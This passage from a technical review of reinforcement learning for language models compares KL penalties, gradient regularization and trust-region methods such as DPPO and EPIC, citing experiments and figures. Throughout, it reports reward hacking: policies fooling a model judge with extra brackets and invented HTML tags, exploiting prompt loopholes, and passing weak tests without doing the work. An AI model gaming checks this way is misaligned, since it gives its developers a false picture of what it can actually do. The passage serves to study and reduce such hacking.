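Ackermann and colleagues next trained models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The reward came from a rule that checked the final answer in one set of runs, and from a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that graded the solution in the other. Both sets of runs also gave some reward for correct formatting. The table shows the true accuracy on test problems.

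| Training method | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Model judge, 0.5B | Model judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, there was little for the KL penalty to prevent. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. With the model judge, the larger policy's accuracy fell to 1.9% without regularization, far below where it started, but stayed at 55.5% with the KL penalty. The penalty improved the smaller policy's accuracy by only 3.5 points. Although the judge was given the correct answer, policies in these experiments learned to exploit it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags.

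The 8-point drop applies to one penalty weight. Ackermann and colleagues set β to 0.05 based on their earlier experiments and did not tune it for mathematics. Liu, Diao and colleagues used a weight 500 times smaller in their reasoning runs and found that it helped preserve variety in the model's responses. A lighter penalty might have lowered the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score much less, but it might also have failed to stop the larger model from exploiting the judge.

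A KL limit is therefore most useful when the reward is easy to fool and least useful when a rule can check the answer. Some developers of large models have dropped it in the latter case. The AlpacaFarm results suggest that a KL penalty can provide benefits beyond those of early stopping. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all those runs early, yet the penalty still improved the 3-billion-parameter model's win rate by 8.6 points. In the 2022 gold-model experiments, by contrast, the penalty had acted like early stopping.

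Using a better judge is another option. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy trained with gradient regularization and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge became about as accurate as one trained without regularization and with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The runs took 84 and 88 minutes, respectively.

Gradient regularization helped even with the rule. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of problems reached 16.2% with regularization. Without it, that accuracy peaked at 15.2% and then fell to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest problems held steady. Ackermann and colleagues describe the unregularized model's focus on easy problems as reward hacking. This is a loose use of the term, since the model's additional correct answers were genuine, but the result suggests that gradient regularization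 also makes optimization more stable.

### Flat but wrong optima

The argument for flatness is that sharp peaks tend to be wrong, but flat regions can be wrong too. If a reward model has learned that lists are good, nearly any answer with a list will score well, however the policy words it. A small change to the policy's parameters then makes little difference to the reward, so gradient regularization does little to steer the policy away from lists. The same applies to labelers' preference for copied sentences, which the GPT-2 reward model learned accurately. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage hacking if the proxy has flat but incorrect maxima, and that the gradient norm would then be a misleading warning sign. They did not see this in their experiments.

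A small outside test was less encouraging. In a preliminary workshop paper, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and measured true reward on versions without it. After one pass through the data, true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularization and 0.19 with ordinary training, but after two passes it was zero for both. All the runs included a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which didn't prevent the collapse either. A loophole that works on every problem, however the answer is worded, could well be a broad, flat optimum, but Deng and colleagues did not measure flatness.

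Their own method stayed above 0.5 after two passes. It first trains the model for a few supervised steps on clean data, then restricts reinforcement learning to the main directions in which those steps changed the parameters. Gradient regularization lacks the information in the clean data and uses only the checker's verdicts, so by Moya and colleagues' argument it can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

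## Training reasoning models and agents without a reference penalty

By early 2025, some developers of reasoning models had dropped the reference penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without the penalty. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition exam, rose from near zero to 50%. An earlier DeepSeek run had reached 47% in twice as many steps. *DAPO* argues that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting point, so a limit on that distance is unnecessary. Its comparison adds five other changes to a plain GRPO run and doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

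Recipes for training agents, which use tools over many steps, have also dropped the KL penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a large model for coding and agent work, removed the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also trained with no KL penalty and no reference policy. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) set β to zero for agents that work by typing commands in a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, reports that in the team's measurements a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, though he gives no figures. The team then sought stability in other ways.

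Other developers have kept a weak penalty or reset the reference model during training, as NVIDIA and DeepSeek did. Lambert notes that open-instruct, the training library that TMax extends, currently has a fixed β of 0.05, although he also shows a healthy reasoning run from the same library with β set to zero.

### What a checked answer changes

Checking final answers with a rule removes the main reason for the penalty, since the rule has no training data for the policy to move away from. DAPO's basic reward is 1 for a matching answer and −1 for any other. DAPO also rewrites problems to have integer answers, because a program might parse more complicated expressions incorrectly.

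Tests for open-ended tasks are harder to get right. Ivison and colleagues used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to review 14,601 terminal tasks that another model had generated. It classified 76.4% as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution, another 10.9% as giving away the answer, and only 7.7% as acceptable. The same model then rewrote most of the faulty tasks. A 9-billion-parameter agent trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the original set. A reference penalty would have been a poor substitute for these repairs, because an agent that skips half the work and passes a weak test may be behaving much as the starting model did.

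Model judges are learned rewards, so using them brings back the original problem, as Ackermann and colleagues' school mathematics runs showed. GLM-5 uses both kinds of reward. Its reasoning stage has no penalty and uses pass-or-fail verdicts from judge models as well as automatic evaluation. A later stage for general conversation combines rules, reward models and language models that write evaluations. The developers say the reward models are more open to hacking, while the written evaluations are more robust but noisier. They also give the model expert human responses as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce verbose, formulaic answers.

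### Rollouts from a slightly different model

As the reference penalty has become less common, the step trust region has become more important. Large runs use two programs: an inference engine that generates rollouts quickly and a training engine that computes gradients. Even with identical parameters, the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Li and colleagues describe a worse case in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks process a token, and the token's probability may then be 0.9 in one engine and 0.001 in the other.

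Rollouts can also be stale, because developers keep all their processors busy by letting the inference engine generate while the training engine updates the parameters. Ivison and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four steps.

Small discrepancies can ruin a run. GLM-5's attention mechanism selects 2,048 earlier pieces of text for each new token. With fast selection code that didn't always pick the same pieces, performance fell drastically within a few steps. Slower, deterministic code solved the problem. Ivison and colleagues' runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. The team stabilised them by computing the model's last layer at higher precision, sampling 32 attempts per task instead of 8, and making the simulated computers more reliable. The last change sometimes let runs that would have collapsed at 300 steps train smoothly to 1,000. Lambert adds that the instability grew once agents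 took more than 10 turns and was absent below five.

A reference penalty doesn't measure any of these discrepancies. GLM-5's reasoning stage handles them by dropping any token whose probability differs between the two engines by more than a factor of 2.

### Why the classical bound fails for long responses

The TRPO theorem bounds the error in predicting a new policy's performance from old rollouts. For a response of T tokens and a reward between 0 and 1, Li and colleagues write the classical version as

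error ≤ T(T − 1)δ,

where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. Length enters twice, as the planning horizon did in the original theorem, because errors become more likely as well as more numerous along a response.

At δ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.99 for 100 tokens, so it is already useless when the largest possible reward is 1. It is 1,677 for 4,096 tokens, as mentioned earlier, and about 430,000 for 65,536 tokens, the limit in most TMax runs. Lowering it to 0.1 at 4,096 tokens would require a δ of 6 billionths of a nat.

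Li and colleagues tighten the bound by directly comparing the two policies' distributions over the first t tokens, instead of adding up the possible differences at each token as the classical argument does. The KL divergence between these distributions is at most (t − 1)δ, so by Pinsker's inequality their total variation distance is at most √((t − 1)δ/2). This limit grows with the square root of t, whereas the classical limit grows in proportion to t. The bound on the total error therefore grows with T^1.5 instead of T², and at 4,096 tokens it drops from 1,677 to 35.

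A further bound uses the total variation distance D between the two policies' distributions over complete responses:

error ≤ 4TεD,

where ε is the largest total variation distance at any one token. With ε = 0.005 and D = 0.05, this gives 4.1. That is 409 times smaller than the classical figure, but it is still above the largest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing at these settings.

### Discarding whole responses

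All of these bounds depend on the token where the two policies differ most. Li and colleagues therefore propose Trust Region Masking, which computes the exact KL divergence between the policies at every token of a response and excludes the whole response from the update if any value exceeds a threshold. They argue that leaving out only the token that exceeded it wouldn't be enough, because the rest of the response continues from text that the new policy might rarely write.

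The guarantee is narrower than the method's description suggests, because it requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model could reach. If the method discards any response, that requirement has failed and the bound no longer applies. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking that at least 70% of responses are accepted. Discarding the rejected responses still removes the noisiest gradients, even when the bound doesn't apply.

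In their experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained stably on mathematics with a threshold of 0.05 nats, while ordinary PPO clipping made the mismatch between the engines worse. That threshold is 500 times the δ in their worked example, so the experiments support the method but not the numerical guarantee. Looser limits on the maximum and average divergence worked only when combined.

Long responses are also more likely to be thrown away. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, the method discards 34% of 4,096-token responses and 99.9% of 65,536-token ones. Li and colleagues propose variants that adjust for length, which agents would need.

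### DPPO: limiting the probability moved

Qi and colleagues replace PPO's ratio test with a test of how much probability has moved. Their method, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), estimates the total variation distance at each token as

|π(token) − μ(token)|,

where π is the policy being trained and μ is the policy that generated the rollout. This is the exact distance if one merges all the other tokens into a single category. When it exceeds a threshold, DPPO ignores any update that would push the token's probability further in the same direction. TMax uses DPPO with a threshold of 0.1.

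With that threshold, DPPO does the opposite of PPO for both tokens in Qi and colleagues' earlier example. It lets the rare token's probability keep rising after it reaches 1%, and blocks any further fall in the common token's probability once it has dropped to 80%. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by keeping the ratio but widening its permitted range for rare tokens. In its example, a token at 1% can rise to 2.4% in one update, compared with 1.2% under PPO.

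DPPO's estimate is zero when the sampled token's probability stays the same, even if the probabilities of other tokens change. Clipping misses these changes too. A version of DPPO that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about as well as the simple version. DPPO also doesn't provide the missing guarantee, because leaving a token out of the loss doesn't bring the two policies closer together.

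Its experimental support is stronger. Qi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO did, but methods with no trust region collapsed despite a very low learning rate. DPPO collapsed too when the researchers measured the policy change from probabilities the training engine had recomputed, instead of those the inference engine had used. Skipping this recomputation also saves about a quarter of the training compute.

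Qi and colleagues then looked for the updates that cause collapse. They started from an unstable method and blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability in a poorly rewarded response after that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. This alone stabilised training, although such updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. They suggest that heavily punishing tokens to which the model assigns high probability damages what it already knows.

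In five larger set-ups with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's wider clipping range and remained stable, while the other methods were often unstable.

### EPIC: limiting cumulative change

Small changes to many tokens can pass any test that treats each token separately. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, every token ratio is 1.01, but the sequence becomes 2.7 times as likely. After 1,000 such tokens, it is about 21,000 times as likely. *EPIC* (Li, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) therefore limits the cumulative ratio r, the product of all the token ratios so far.

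They measure the change as r − 1 − log r, the same form as the K3 estimator. Its average over rollouts equals the KL divergence between the old and new distributions over the first t tokens. For increases, the limit is 0.002 × t / p, where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the old policy gave those tokens. With t = 100 and p = 0.8, the limit is 0.25, so r can reach 1.88. The sequence that had become 2.7 times as likely is over the limit, so raising its probability further does not improve the objective. The limit for decreases is a quarter as large.

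In principle, the cumulative ratio would correct exactly for the difference between the policies, but it can become extremely large. EPIC therefore uses the ratio's t-th root in the objective, which makes the gradients steadier but the correction inexact.

Li, Wu and colleagues compared clipping methods on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. They made eight updates on each batch, so the rollouts became quite stale. They averaged the scores over four mathematics benchmarks and three runs.

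| Method | What it limits | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Each token's ratio | 28.7% |
| GSPO | One length-adjusted ratio for the whole response | 32.8% |
| Cai and colleagues' method | Each token's ratio, more loosely for rare tokens | 33.0% |
| DAPO | Each token's ratio, with a higher upper limit | 35.5% |
| EPIC | The cumulative ratio up to each token | 39.3% |

EPIC's lead is substantial, but the comparison omits DPPO, so it doesn't show which of the two newer ideas works better. Each method's score also comes from the checkpoint that did best on these same benchmarks, which probably makes all the scores a little too high. Developers haven't settled on one approach. According to *EPIC*, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 clip individual tokens, while Ling-2.6 and Qwen-AgentWorld clip whole responses.

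### What still limits drift

None of these step limits caps the total distance from the starting model, but reinforcement learning may still stay fairly close to it. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026), which Lambert summarises, found that training on a model's own responses tends to produce solutions to a new task that are near the original model. The KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot of its other abilities, with an R² of 0.96. Training on the model's own responses rather than a fixed dataset accounted for reinforcement learning's entire advantage over supervised fine-tuning.

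A simple case shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model solves a problem a quarter of the time. The nearest policy that always solves it keeps the model's correct answers in their existing proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log 4, or about 1.4 nats. Supervised training on someone else's solutions can require a much larger divergence for the same accuracy, because the model might hardly ever write those solutions itself. But nothing enforces the tendency to stay close. If the checker is faulty, the nearest policy that satisfies it also keeps the starting model's outputs that exploit its faults.

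The divergence in that study is the forward KL, whereas a reference penalty uses the reverse KL. A penalty may therefore be an indirect way to prevent forgetting. GLM-5's developers deal with forgetting at the end of training. In a final stage, the model writes responses, and each token earns a reward of

log [π_teacher(token) / π(token)],

where the teacher is a checkpoint from an earlier stage that specialised in that kind of prompt. On average, this reward is minus the reverse KL from the teacher. GLM-5 thus has no reference penalty while it learns to reason, but its last stage pulls it towards several of its own earlier versions.

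### When a penalty preserves the wrong answers

With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal penalised policy multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore the same as in the starting model, on every prompt and at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), a workshop study from November, shows that ordinary training can lower or raise this share because all prompts share the same parameters. If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one prompt, the rejections on the others also train the model to avoid it there, but if the checker accepts it everywhere, training on every prompt reinforces it.

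They tested this on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a transformer small enough that they could calculate the probability of all 100 possible answers. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer on each problem. At first, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training without a penalty, the share was 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer and 16% when all the problems shared one. With a shared wrong answer, the result varied widely between runs, and at a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points. When every problem had its own copy of the model, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

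A reference penalty with β = 0.3 removed the beneficial effect. In the case with separate wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that were wrong returned to its starting level, and accuracy was 82.1% instead of 97.8%. Most of that loss comes from the restored errors, since accuracy can't exceed about 87% if 13% of accepted answers are wrong. The rest is probably due to slower learning on hard problems. At this β, a correct answer that starts at 1% probability reaches only about 22% under the optimal policy.

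The model had 101,706 parameters, and the researchers planted the wrong answers in its initial training data. The learning rate also affected whether training suppressed or amplified those answers. The experiment shows that a penalty can preserve hacks that training would otherwise remove, but it doesn't show how often this happens in large models.

### Runs that mix tests and learned judges

Many developers now train one model on both checked answers and learned scores, although the case for a reference penalty is much stronger for the learned scores. The newer step limits can't replace the penalty there, because they don't stop a policy from exploiting reward errors. Qi and colleagues also trained two models against a frozen reward model, and DPPO reached higher scores than GRPO, more quickly. One of the resulting models had an 81% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, so the gains extended beyond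 the reward model's own scores. But a method that optimises a flawed reward faster may also overoptimize it sooner.

A developer could apply the penalty only to prompts with learned rewards. But all prompts share the model's parameters, so training on mathematics also changes how the model answers other questions, and a penalty on those answers could limit what it learns in mathematics. TMax's comparison of training with and without a penalty used only tests, and Ackermann and colleagues ran their rule and their judge separately, so neither shows how the two kinds of reward interact. Finding out would take matched runs on the same mixture, with people judging the open-ended answers. It is also unclear whether a penalty would improve those answers more than spending the same effort on better judges, as Ivison and colleagues did with their tests.
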